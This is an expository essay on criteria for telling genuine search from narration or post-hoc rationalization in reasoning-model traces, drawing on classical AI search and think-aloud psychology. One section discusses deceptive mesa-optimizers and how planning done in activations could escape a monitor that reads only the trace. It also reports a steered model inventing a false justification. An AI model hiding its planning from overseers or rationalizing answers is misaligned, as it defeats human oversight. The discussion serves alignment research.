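# Criteria for recognizing genuine search in natural-language reasoning traces

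## Reasoning traces and the question of what they record

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write at length before it answers. The text between the question and the final answer is the reasoning trace, also known as a chain of thought. Much of it reads like the notes of somebody working through a problem, with a method, a check, a remark that the result cannot be right, and then another method. *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for developers, says that the company's model Claude "tries approaches, checks intermediate results, and abandons paths that do not hold up". This describes search, but whether the description is true of Claude or any other model is disputed, and reading the trace is not enough to find out.

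### How a model comes to write a trace

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Each run of the network is called a forward pass. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence, and runs the network again. A trace can reach tens of thousands of tokens, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models*, and each token takes one forward pass. The model ends the trace by producing a marker, then generates the answer in the same way, with the whole trace as part of its input.

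This arrangement means that the trace can contribute to the computation. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that a single pass, because its depth is fixed, cannot in general carry out a procedure that chooses each step based on the last and runs for as long as the problem requires. Writing gets around this limit because the model can write down a partial result and condition later passes on it. But later passes also draw on the internal activations computed at earlier positions, so producing a stretch of text can let the network compute something that isn't written in it.

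Training does little to decide between these uses. Rewards that a rule or a verifier can check have become the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning, according to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese company DeepSeek, sets out in detail how this works. DeepSeek started from a network that could already continue ordinary text. For each training question it sampled 16 outputs and scored each one on two points: whether the final answer was correct, and whether the reasoning sat between the required tags. It then compared each score *r* with the rest of its group:

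A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_16)) / std(r_1, …, r_16)

Training makes outputs with a positive advantage A more likely and outputs with a negative A less likely. Because A is a single number for the whole output, training gives the same weight to the sentence that found the solution and the sentence that contributed nothing.

The first model trained this way, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Its outputs grew longer although nothing rewarded length, and partway through training the word "wait" suddenly became more common. In an example DeepSeek published, the model squares both sides of an equation twice, reaches a quartic, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It starts over, but in the rest of the excerpt it repeats the first squaring and proposes the same second one. The excerpt contains the language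 of backtracking but no different candidate, though one may have followed.

Some of the training for the finished model, R1, targeted the text of its traces. DeepSeek first fine-tuned it on thousands of examples of conversational, human-looking reasoning. It later rewarded traces for the share of their words in the target language, which made them more readable but slightly reduced performance. It also applied a safety reward to the trace as well as the answer. None of this training tested whether the trace played any part in finding the answer.

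Rewarding correct answers does not always make a model's answers depend on its trace, though a model that uses its trace well should get more answers right. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested this on 40 puzzle-like tasks, mainly with a three-billion-parameter model. They cut each trace short at every token, forced an answer, and compared the probability of the model's final answer at that point with its probability after the full trace. If the two hardly differ anywhere, the trace makes little difference to the answer. During training, this measure of causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended close to zero. On the tasks where traces ended up both unimportant and uninformative, a copy of the model trained to answer directly did about as well or better. Importance rose reliably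 only where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points. Small models trained on outcomes therefore seem to rely on the trace when they need it, but write one even when they don't.

### Search, narration and rationalization

Suppose a model is asked to find two whole numbers that add up to 13 and multiply to 36. It writes that it will try 3 and 12, that these fail because they add up to 15, and that it will try 4 and 9, which work. It then answers 4 and 9. This passage could be at least three different things.

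The trace could be search, which is roughly generating candidates, evaluating them, and using the evaluations to decide what to do next. If so, the model moved on because it had written 15. If we stopped the model just after the first sum, changed the 15 to 13, and let it continue, it should tend to settle on 3 and 12, or else write more text and discover that the sum is wrong.

The passage could instead be narration, meaning text that reads like a search while the computation that determines the answer happens separately in the activations. In that case, the model should still arrive at 4 and 9 after the edit, whatever sum the text gives for 3 and 12. It should even do so if the words are replaced with a row of dots. Shortening the row might still make the answer worse, because the network may need the extra forward passes even if it doesn't use the meaning of the words.

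A trace could also be post-hoc rationalization, in which the answer comes first and the text argues for it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, call such an answer "pre-committed". If an answer is pre-committed, the model should still give it when the trace is deleted. If a step is edited instead, the text that follows should return to the same conclusion, either by inventing an objection to the edit or without giving a reason. When Cox and colleagues pushed a model's activations toward the wrong answer to a sports question as it wrote, the model justified that answer by claiming that Lionel Messi is a basketball player.

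An unchanged answer does not by itself count against search, because a model that is searching carefully may notice a planted error, write a correction and return to 4 and 9. A changed answer is not by itself evidence of search either. Cox and colleagues tested five small models, none above nine billion parameters, on four kinds of two-option question. When they replaced the trace with an ellipsis, at most 20% of answers changed in 18 of the 20 pairings of model and task. Changes were more common when they inserted a misleading trace. Every model switched more than half the time on spotting anachronisms, the task on which writing a trace helped accuracy least. These models did not need a trace to answer, yet they followed a misleading one when given it. A model's response to planted text therefore shows that it reads the trace, but not that it needed its own trace to reach its answer.

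A model could search in one paragraph of a trace and rationalize in the next, so the readings are best applied to individual passages.

### Faithfulness and validity

Nwadike and colleagues call a trace faithful when it reflects the information the model relied on to reach its answer, and valid when its steps are correct and consistent with one another. A trace can have either property without the other. A model that recalls the answer to a textbook exercise and then writes out a flawless derivation has produced a valid trace that is not faithful. If the model instead makes an addition error in its trace and that error leads to a wrong answer, the trace is faithful but invalid.

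Whether a trace records a search depends on its faithfulness, and testing that means intervening on the model or looking inside it. Validity is much easier to check, since a reader or a program can go through the steps without examining the model, but it doesn't establish whether a search took place. A search that rejects a good candidate because of an arithmetic error is still a search, and a flawless proof with no dead ends may not record one.

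### Why success does not settle the matter

Recall from training data can no longer explain all the solutions that models produce, as sceptics had claimed for some time. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step, and that independent mathematicians ran it through several checkers. Nobody had a proof for the model to remember, so some process had to find one.

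The result does not show where that process ran. A person was involved, and a finished proof contains only the route that worked. More generally, quite different mechanisms can produce the same correct answer, as Nwadike and colleagues point out about benchmark scores. Their argument about the limits of a single pass suggests that long problems need many passes, and hence a long trace, but it does not follow that the words in the trace describe what the passes compute.

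Researchers disagree about what reasoning traces record. Quanta Magazine's July 2026 essay *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* presents the views of people on both sides, none of whom denies that the models get results. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suspects that a model performs "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning. On his account, the trace fills the model's input with material that makes a good continuation more likely, much as a person might mumble related words to jog their memory, and the meaning of the words hardly matters. His laboratory replaced a model's correct traces with incorrect or irrelevant ones and saw no loss of performance on a formal reasoning task. Researchers at New York University got strings of dots to work in place of a readable trace. Researchers from Northeastern University and Berkeley found that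 between 30% and 60% of the steps in traces from leading open models had minimal causal effect on the answer.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses much of the critical literature. An Apple paper found that reasoning models fail on puzzles past a certain difficulty, which he attributes to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. In May 2026, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, an open question in geometry. Bubeck thinks it reasoned as a human would, without a proof checker.

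Neither side has quite the evidence it needs. The experiments with dots and swapped traces show that a trace can work without meaning anything, but they do not show that traces in the strongest models are meaningless. Every researcher Quanta Magazine spoke to accepted that findings from small open models may not carry over. And if 30% to 60% of steps had minimal effect, a large share had more. In Kambhampati's account, the model stitches together a plausible result that can then be verified, which already sounds like generating and testing, with the testing done outside the trace. Bubeck can point to a spectacular success, but OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, which two human experts produced with the help of another of the company's models.

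### What outsiders can examine

OpenAI does not show customers raw reasoning tokens, but they can request a summary. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes "thought summaries" as condensed versions of the model's raw thoughts. Anthropic has no setting that returns the raw trace, and its summaries are written by a different model from the one doing the reasoning. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full thinking, while the Claude 4 models return summaries.

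A summary is a poor substitute for the full reasoning trace when trying to detect search. According to Anthropic's guide, the summary preserves the key ideas, but it may leave out a repeated check or a line of attack dropped after two sentences, and those details would separate search from narration. Outsiders can also do little to test the reasoning by experiment. When Anthropic's interface returns an empty thinking block with an encrypted copy of the reasoning, it ignores any text a customer writes into the block, so the customer can't change a step there and see what happens. Outsiders can't examine activations either, because the companies don't release the weights of these models.

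This is why most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen series, which anyone can download, run, edit and probe. Many of the models in these studies are small. Yu and colleagues, for example, used models with at most seven billion parameters. Outside researchers know least about the systems that prove famous theorems.

### Why alignment researchers ask

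Where search happens matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims their makers intend. Alignment researchers have long worried about mesa-optimizers, learned models that are themselves optimizers, and most of all about one that plans to deceive its overseers. Such planning requires comparing courses of action somewhere. If trained networks are mostly bundles of heuristics, quick rules that turn a situation into a response without weighing alternatives, then explicit search would be rare inside a forward pass and would occur mainly in text, spread over many passes. A deceptive plan of any length would have to be written down, and a developer with access to the raw trace could look for it. This depends on networks being mostly heuristics, which may be false, and on the trace being faithful. If the trace is narration, the planning could happen in the activations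 while the text is about something else, and a monitor that reads only the text would miss it.

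## What counts as search in classical AI

Researchers in artificial intelligence had an account of search long before language models existed. Its best-known early statement is *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Turing Award lecture. They proposed that stating a problem means specifying a test for solutions and a generator of possible solutions, and that solving it means generating something that passes the test.

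A solver can have a test for a solution without knowing how to produce one directly. Any chess player can recognize checkmate, but for most positions nobody has a procedure that goes straight to the winning moves, so players and programs consider possible moves and estimate how good they are. Newell and Simon thought this resolved a puzzle from Plato's *Meno* about how anyone can look for something without already knowing what it is, because a solver who has the test will recognize the solution on producing it.

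The generator can modify earlier candidates instead of starting afresh each time. Newell and Simon claimed that computers and people solve problems by generating structures and progressively modifying them until one is a solution. They called this heuristic search. Trying every possibility takes too long, so a solver needs information about what to try first.

### Making 24

Suppose the problem is to make 24 from 4, 7, 8 and 8, using each number exactly once and only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.

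A *state* is a situation the solver can be in. In this game, it is the set of numbers still on the table, and the initial state is {4, 7, 8, 8}. An *operator* turns one state into another, here by replacing two numbers with the result of combining them. For example, multiplying 8 by 4 leads to {7, 8, 32}. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026), a study of a similar game, calls this kind of update a state transition. The *goal test* checks whether the only number left is 24.

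*Depth* is the number of operators applied since the start. Each one leaves one number fewer, so every complete attempt has a depth of three. *Breadth*, or the branching factor, is the number of moves available from a state. At the start there are six pairs of numbers and six ways to combine each pair, because order matters for subtraction and division. That makes 36 moves. With three numbers left there are 18, and with two there are 6, so the number of possible sequences is at most

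36 × 18 × 6 = 3,888

Other counts are possible. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, give 1,152 paths for a game with four numbers, which comes from allowing one order per operation (24 × 12 × 4). *Understanding When Tree of Thoughts Succeeds* (2024) treats 4 + 7 and 7 + 4 as different moves, which gives 9,216 (48 × 24 × 8). Repeated numbers reduce the number of distinct states. Because the two 8s are interchangeable, the 36 opening moves lead to only 22 different states.

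A computer could try all of these instantly, but the total grows exponentially with depth. Six starting numbers allow about 21 million sequences by the first method of counting.

One search for 24 might go like this:

- Start with 4, 7, 8, 8.
- 8 × 4 = 32, which leaves 7, 8, 32.
- 32 − 8 = 24, which leaves 7, 24. The target is there, but the 7 is unused.
- Go back to the start: 4, 7, 8, 8.
- 8 ÷ 8 = 1, which leaves 1, 4, 7.
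- 7 − 1 = 6, which leaves 4, 6.
- 6 × 4 = 24, which leaves only 24.

The state {7, 24} is a dead end, which *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* (2026) defines as a state from which the solver cannot reach the goal. The six remaining moves give 31, 168, 17, −17, 24/7 and 7/24, none of which is 24. *Backtracking* means giving up the current line and resuming from an earlier state. This solver went back further than necessary. From {7, 8, 32} it could have taken 7 × 8 = 56 and then 56 − 32 = 24, so its first move was sound. A process can still count as search if it is wasteful or abandons a good line too early.

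*A Generic Searching Algorithm*, from David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, describes search as a loop over the *frontier*, the set of paths that the solver has reached but not yet extended. The algorithm removes a path from the frontier and returns it if it ends in a goal. Otherwise it extends the path by every possible next step and adds the results to the frontier. If the frontier runs out, there is no solution. Strategies differ in how they pick the next path. Breadth-first search takes the oldest, so it looks at every state one move from the start before any state two moves away. Depth-first search takes the newest, so it follows one path to its end, then backs up to the nearest untried alternative.

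A *heuristic* is an estimate of how promising a state is. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) used a heuristic for this type of game that measures how far the sum of the remaining numbers is from the target. It can mislead, since the dead end {7, 24} sums to 31, which is 7 away from the target, while {4, 6} is one move from success but sums to 10, which is 14 away.

Language models can supply such estimates too. *Tree of Thoughts as a Classical Heuristic Search Problem* (Sharon, 2026) applies the classical terms to Tree of Thoughts. In this method, an ordinary program manages the tree while a language model proposes steps and rates the results, for instance as sure, maybe or impossible. According to Sharon, the version for the game of 24 keeps the best few states at each depth and permanently discards the others. This version never backtracks, but it still generates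 alternatives, ranks them and uses the ranking to decide which to keep.

### A trace with only the solution

Suppose a model is given the same four numbers and writes only 8 ÷ 8 = 1, 7 − 1 = 6, 6 × 4 = 24. Each line is correct and the answer passes the test, but the text contains no failed candidates and no comparison between moves. It doesn't show how the model arrived at 8 ÷ 8 out of 36 possible openings.

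The model may have remembered the solution or recognized a familiar pattern, as expert chess players do. Newell and Simon estimated that master-level play relies on around 50,000 patterns, and noted that grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches. Or the model may have compared several openings in its activations and written down only the one it chose.

A single string of text can record failed branches and returns to earlier states as well as the solution. *A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) gives an example in the format that Gandhi and colleagues devised, where the task is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 5. The trace starts with 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves the 3 unused. It continues with 3 + 10 and 10 − 3, returns to the start, fails again with 2 × 3 = 6, and then reaches the solution with 2 + 3 = 5 and 5 + 5 = 10. The model cannot delete a token, but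 it can backtrack by writing down an earlier state and continuing from there. Sharon, by contrast, calls ordinary chain of thought linear and non-backtracking because the model commits to each step it writes.

Gandhi and colleagues tested what difference the missing material makes. They ran simple search programs on 500,000 problems with four numbers each, then trained one 250-million-parameter model on the full records of these searches and another on correct solutions only. The first model solved 51.27% of new problems and the second 25.73%, even though 43% of the searches in the first model's training data had failed. The records included the states, goal checks and returns but not the heuristic values, so a reader can see that a search turned back but not always why.

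The comparison came out differently when Qin and colleagues gave the models equal computing power. They let a model trained only on solutions make many separate attempts, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was correct. On the numbers game, this model beat one trained to write out its search, but on Sudoku it lost. Each attempt contained one candidate and no rejections, but the model and the checker together were generating and testing across many traces, so no single trace recorded the search. Qin and colleagues also trained a model on search records with one step removed. It did about as well as the solutions-only model, which suggests that it could carry out the missing step without writing it.

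### Choosing steps and knowing when to stop

Nwadike and colleagues give a more general definition, meant for evaluating reasoning traces. A process starts from an input x and passes through a series of states:

s_1 = f_1(x), s_2 = f_2(s_1), …, s_k = f_k(s_{k−1})

At each step, a search procedure selects the transition f_t based on the previous state. It halts at the smallest k for which H(x, s_k) = 1, where H tests whether the procedure has reached the goal. On this account, search differs from other multi-step procedures because its intermediate states determine both what comes next and when to stop.

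The search for 24 fits this definition, as long as the state includes a record of previous attempts. If the state were only the available numbers, a solver that returned to the start would be in the same situation as when it chose 8 × 4, with no reason to choose differently. A trace provides the record automatically, because the failed attempt is still in the text when the model writes the next line.

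But the definition also covers procedures that involve no search. Euclid's algorithm finds the largest whole number that divides two others by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until the two are equal. Starting from 24 and 18, it gives 6 and 18, then 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, so the answer is 6. The current pair determines which subtraction comes next and when to stop, as the definition requires. Yet no step involves considering an alternative, and none could turn out to be a mistake.

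Newell and Simon were deliberately just as permissive. They counted solving the equation AX + B = CX + D as search. The solver notices an unwanted CX on the right and subtracts it from both sides, then does the same with the B on the left and divides by A − C. They conceded that this might seem an odd example, since it involves a few trials and no errors, and described it as a tree with a branching factor of one. The solver knows enough about equations to generate only useful steps, and they were interested in how such knowledge can shrink a search.

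In both procedures every step is safe, because each new equation has the same solution as the last and each new pair of numbers has the same largest common divisor. In the game of 24, a move can lose the solution. For example, 24 can be made from {4, 7, 8, 8} but not from {7, 24}. The solver therefore needs a way to tell whether it has lost the solution. *A Generic Searching Algorithm* draws a related distinction between two types of choice. In the first, if one option fails, the others would have failed too, so it does not matter which the solver takes, as with whether the CX or the B goes first. In the second, one option may fail where another would succeed, and the solver has to search unless an oracle identifies the right one.

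Nwadike and colleagues' definition is also too narrow, because it excludes searches that never reach the goal. A solver who tries every way to make 24 from four 1s and establishes that none works has carried out a search, but there is no k at which H equals 1.

These objections matter when the aim is to distinguish search from other step-by-step work. They do not affect Nwadike and colleagues' argument about the limits of a single forward pass, which repeated subtraction illustrates as well as any other example.

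### Searching over something other than solutions

In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) asked what kind of thing the alternatives in a search are, because they wanted to know what to look for inside a neural network. They began with algorithms that nearly everyone accepts as search, such as the Monte Carlo tree search used in game-playing programs, and with disputed cases such as natural selection. These processes tend to generate candidate solutions, evaluate them and use the evaluations to refine the next candidates.

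People often search differently, by looking for constraints, the conditions that any solution has to meet, and using them to rule out many candidate solutions at once. A chess player might look for threats, since every successful plan has to deal with them. A threat is not a possible move or plan, so an observer who watched only for proposed moves would overlook this part of the search.

*What's General-Purpose Search* (johnswentworth, 2022) describes planning a trip to the grocery store. The planner has many stores to choose from but little free time, so they first look for a free slot, preferably just before going home because of the frozen food. Then they pick a store near wherever they will be. They never draw up complete trips and discard the bad ones. A commenter, Leon Lang, objected that something still has to go through the options, if only to find the free slot. johnswentworth replied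 that this is fine once the subproblem is small, and that most of the work is in making it that small.

The game of 24 can go the same way. A solver might start from 24 = 17 + 7, which means making 17 from 4, 8 and 8. That is impossible, so it tries 24 = 6 × 4, which means making 6 from 7, 8 and 8. Since 6 is 7 − 1 and 8 ÷ 8 is 1, the problem is solved. The solver has considered two subgoals and rejected one without making a wrong move with the given numbers. Its written solution would have the same three lines as before.

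Sometimes the search is for a better way to describe the problem. Newell and Simon discuss a checkerboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed, and ask whether 31 tiles, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 that remain. Trying every arrangement would take far too long. But the missing corners are the same color, and each tile covers one square of each color, so the tiles cannot cover the board. Newell and Simon suspected that a solver who sees this is still searching, but through possible representations instead of possible coverings.

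Hudson (2024), in *Searching for Searching for Search*, tried to write a definition broad enough for all of this. On Hudson's account, a process may search over actions, over outcomes, or over intermediate points such as the chokepoints of a maze. In each round it may do any of ten things with its options:

- generate new ones, or eliminate some;
- evaluate them by giving each a score, or compare them without scores;
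- modify them;
- merge several into fewer, or split them into more;
- rearrange them;
- select some to work on further;
- keep them as they are while changing how it considers the input, which Hudson calls thinking.

These substeps overlap. For example, merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other. The full definition describes a process that generates initial sets of options, repeatedly uses existing sets to generate new ones, and ends by choosing a single action. Hudson believed this covered everything anyone could reasonably call search, but judged it "far too broad" to help find search in a network. A set can contain just one option, so even repeated subtraction arguably qualifies.

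Hudson suggested looking for individual substeps, such as evaluation or modification, instead of search as a whole, because they are easier to define. That advice was for people studying activations, where any of the substeps would be hard to find. In a trace they are easy to find, at least on the surface. "The 7 is unused" is an evaluation, and "go back to the start" eliminates an option. But a substep on its own is weak evidence of search, because in a search the evaluation has to affect what happens to the options. An editor evaluates sentences without searching for anything, and a group can generate ideas and then do what it had already planned.

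### A working definition and its borderline cases

In reading traces, a process counts as search if it generates candidates that may be wrong, evaluates them, and uses the evaluations to select one, continue with it, or go back. A candidate can be a full or partial solution, a next step, a constraint, or a subgoal. The process must be one that would have continued differently if the evaluation had come out the other way.

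This definition is narrower than Newell and Simon's usage. It excludes routine algebra and repeated subtraction, where no step is in doubt. *Searching State Space*, a set of teaching notes, likewise treats sorting a list as needing no search, because people have designed an algorithm for that specific problem. But the definition does not require success or backtracking.

Deliberation also does not require more than one candidate, as Oliver Sourbut pointed out in a comment on johnswentworth's post. His example is someone who fits a line to data by recalling a standard formula, judging that it will work, and applying it. Sourbut counts this as deliberation because the person might have proposed something else, or judged that the data had too many dimensions for the formula to be practical. He does not count applying the formula as search.

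Binary search barely qualifies as search. It finds a name in an alphabetical list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the name, and repeating. Each middle entry is a candidate that may be wrong, and the comparison determines where to look next. But every comparison is conclusive, so the algorithm never needs to backtrack, and it checks at most ten entries in a list of a thousand names.

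Gradient descent, the method used to train neural networks, keeps a single candidate and repeatedly adjusts it in whatever direction reduces the error. To find the x that minimizes (x − 3)², it might start at 0, then move to 1.5, 2.25 and closer to 3. Hudson classes gradient descent as search, while NicholasKees and janus note that not everyone agrees. It counts under the working definition because each value of x may be wrong and the slope at that point determines the next one. But it is a limited form of search, since it never compares two candidates and, in its basic version, does not undo a step that increased the error. The counterpart in a trace is a model that drafts a complete answer, criticizes it and revises it. Sharon likens this to climbing a hill. It works well if the first draft is roughly right, but tends to get stuck if the draft is fundamentally flawed.

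A proof with no false starts, such as the three-line solution for 24, is harder to classify. If the model compared 8 ÷ 8 with other openings without writing them down, the solution came from a search. It also came from a search if the model considered only 8 ÷ 8 but would have tried another opening had it judged that one useless. If the model reproduced a memorized solution, there was no search. The text is identical in all three cases, so telling them apart requires evidence about what the model would have written if 8 ÷ 8 had looked unpromising.

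## How psychologists infer search from spoken thought

When a person writes down only the three-line solution for 24, it is unclear whether they searched for it, just as it is with a model. Psychologists who study problem solving have therefore used a method called protocol analysis, in which they ask people to think aloud and try to reconstruct the search from the transcript, or protocol.

### From speech to a graph

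The analyst first has to decide how the solver represents the problem. VanLehn (1988), in *Problem Solving and Cognitive Skill Acquisition*, describes a nine-year-old girl solving a puzzle aloud. Three men called Large, Medium and Small, weighing 200, 120 and 80 pounds, want to cross a river in a boat that holds 200 pounds. Nearly everything she said consisted of the verb "sail", the men's names and the boat. VanLehn concluded that a state, for her, was a list of who was on which bank, and that her only operator was sailing some passengers from one bank to the other. She never mentioned how much weight was in the boat, so he left it out of the states. He justified this by simplicity and accepted that further experiments might prove him wrong.

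The analyst then cuts the transcript into segments, each about one thing, and codes them. Suppose another solver says, "Large goes across. But then he has to bring the boat back. So Medium and Small go first." The first segment is an operator, and it leads to a state with Large and the boat on the far bank. The second evaluates that state. The third is another operator, which only makes sense if all three men are still on the near bank, so the solver must have returned to the initial state.

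Finally, the analyst draws the result as a problem behavior graph. *Protocol Analysis as a Task for Artificial Intelligence* (Waterman and Newell, 1971) describes each node as a state of the solver's knowledge and each branch as an operator. Time runs from left to right and then down the page. When the solver returns to an earlier state, the analyst draws a new node for that state at the start of a new row. In the river example, the top row runs from the start to Large on the far bank, and the row below runs from the start again to Medium and Small on the far bank. This layout lets a reader see the backtracking without reading the solver's words.

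### One chess player's protocol

*An Example of Human Chess Play* (Newell and Simon, 1964) analyzes one player of moderate strength, active in a college chess club. Newell and Simon showed him a position from the middle of a game, asked him to choose White's next move, and recorded him talking for almost 17 minutes.

Newell and Simon put each assertion, question or considered move from the chess player's transcript on its own line and wrote a short code beside it. The coding had to separate moves the player was trying out from relations he saw on the board. When he said "his Queen is threatening my Knight's Pawn", he was describing the position. When he said that a bishop could take a knight and went on to Black's reply, he was considering a move. Some passages were harder to code, such as a string of captures in which it was unclear which ones followed from the capture before and which ones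 corrected it. The answer affected the shape of the search tree, because only a correction counts as backtracking. They chose the only reading that fitted the rest of the transcript.

The finished tree contained 64 positions, and the player had explicitly mentioned all but four. He would follow one line a long way with hardly any branching, return to the position on the board, and start again. He did this 23 times but used only eight different first moves, because he often went back over a line to extend it or try another reply. The psychologist Adriaan de Groot had already seen this pattern in other players and named it progressive deepening. It differs from depth-first search, which backs up only to the nearest untried alternative. Newell and Simon pointed out that progressive deepening puts little strain on memory. The board stays in view, so a player who loses track of a line can drop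 it and start again.

A transcript with many returns could still be narration, so what came just before each return matters. Newell and Simon proposed that the player would keep analyzing the same first move if a line turned out well for White, and switch to another if it turned out badly. Of the 21 episodes that bore on this rule, 16 followed it, two broke it, and in three a different rule took priority. The player's evaluations therefore correlated with what he considered next, as they should in a search. But this evidence comes from one transcript, and Newell and Simon tested the rule on the transcript it was meant to describe. They acknowledged that they could show only that their account was sufficient to produce the behavior, not that it was necessary.

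The player settled on the bishop capture, which is the winning move, though he seems to have missed several of the position's essential features.

### Automating the coding

Hand coding is slow and relies on the analyst's judgment. Waterman and Newell wanted a program to do it by fixed rules. Their first version, PAS-I, handled puzzles in which letters stand for digits in an addition sum. A person still divided the transcript into segments. The program then looked for key words in each segment, turned them into statements such as "D is 5", matched these with operators, and added the results to the graph.

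People leave out steps when they talk, so PAS-I has to fill them in. In one illustration, the solver knows that R is 7 but has not said how, so the program works backward. If D is 5, the column D + D produces a carry of 1. If the solver also assumed that L is 3, then L + L plus the carry makes 7. PAS-I adds these steps to the graph because they fit what the solver already knew. It also infers that the solver has returned to an earlier state when a new statement contradicts something on the current line. The program then abandons that part of the line and resumes from the earlier state.

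A problem behavior graph can therefore contain steps and returns that the person never said aloud. PAS-I also cannot show that someone was not searching, because it turns every transcript into a path through states.

Language models have since made it practical to code speech on a large scale. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 700 people online to play the game of 24. They asked 640 of them to think aloud and used the other 60 as a silent control group. Each person had up to three minutes for each of ten problems, and software prompted anyone who had gone quiet. After removing recordings with no relevant content, and some others, the researchers had 4,947 attempts from 541 people.

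A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings. A language model then read each transcript and wrote a short program that built a graph, with sets of remaining numbers as nodes and arithmetic operations as branches. If the speaker set a subgoal, such as making 6 and 4, the graph linked it backward from 24. Another program checked the arithmetic and sent faulty graphs back for correction up to five times.

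To measure accuracy, two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand. They compared graphs by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one graph into another, adjusted for graph size. All seven language models they tried matched the human coders less closely than the humans matched each other, though the best models came close. The researchers call the agreement between models and humans moderate. Coding everything by hand would have taken about 816 hours, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it in under two hours for $74.

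The graphs showed which parts of the search space people explored. People tried more operations when they failed than when they succeeded. Different people also followed the same two- and three-step sequences much more often than would be expected from a program making random legal moves. People rarely tried division. Of those who failed a problem that required it, 47% had never tried it, which suggests that they failed because they did not generate the right candidate. Only 9% of attempts included a subgoal. People who set exactly one subgoal succeeded more often than those who set none (65% against 53%), but this pattern was weaker or not statistically significant when two other language models did the coding.

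Wurgaft and colleagues state that they assume people solve these problems by searching through states, so their graphs can describe a search but cannot test whether one occurred. The graphs also miss some kinds of search. A remark such as "There has to be some multiplication here" has no place in the graph because it expresses a constraint rather than a state or an operation. A solver who works mainly with constraints would therefore seem to be doing very little.

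### The dispute over verbal reports

Inferring search from spoken thought depends on people being able to say what they are thinking. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often cannot report what caused their behavior and give a plausible theory instead. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers chose which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No shopper mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied it when the researchers suggested it.

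Nisbett and Wilson also used an older problem-solving experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords hanging from a ceiling, but the cords were too far apart for a person to hold one and reach the other. After people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Many of them then tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum, typically within 45 seconds. Asked how they had thought of it, they said things like "It just dawned on me." Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. Some people had first seen a different hint that didn't help, and all of them credited that one.

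People who correctly report what influenced their thinking may have guessed well rather than had access to it. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by comparing people's reports with outsiders' guesses. Participants read about a job applicant, rated her, and said how much five details had influenced them, such as her looks or the fact that she had spilled coffee. The outsiders only guessed how much such details would influence someone. For ratings of intelligence, the participants' reports had a correlation of 0.94 with the true effects, and the outsiders' guesses had one of 0.98. For ratings of how much participants liked the applicant, the reports did not correlate positively with the true effects (−0.31), and the outsiders were no better. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

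This standard is demanding because people who know their own reasons will still do no better than an outsider if those reasons are obvious enough to guess. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) calls the comparison confounded and the review of earlier research selective. The correlations are also based on only five details.

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that the value of a report depends on when people make it and what the researcher asks for. They assumed a standard model of memory in which a small short-term store holds whatever a person is attending to. People who think aloud put the contents of that store into words. This may slow them down, particularly if they are thinking in images, but should not change the course of their thinking. People who explain their reasons afterward must retrieve what they can from long-term memory and infer the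 rest.

Psychologists can test the model by comparing people who think aloud with people who work silently. In one experiment that Ericsson and Simon reviewed, 40 people who thought aloud solved about as many problems as 20 who did not, but took around 50% longer. In another, seven people proving theorems aloud explored essentially the same parts of the problem as 64 who worked silently. Asking people for reasons, however, did change their performance. Those who had to justify each move in the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, later did better on a harder version. The 2025 study fits this pattern. Talking added about seven seconds per problem, and the success rate was 49% with talking and 53% in silence, a difference just short of statistical significance. The same problems were hard for both groups.

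Ericsson and Simon also pointed out a neglected detail of Maier's experiment. Everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step remembered the hint. The people who did not remember it got the idea all at once, so the idea may have passed through their attention too briefly for them to report it.

Psychologists accepted that spoken reports have gaps. People do not report how they recognize a face, and they have little to report about a practiced skill. They also tend to go quiet when a problem becomes demanding, which may be when the search is most active. Still, what people do say can match their actions closely. In a study of a sliding-tile puzzle, whenever solvers reversed a pair of moves, they also said something negative about those moves. The experimenter could see the reversals, so this evidence of backtracking did not depend on speech alone.

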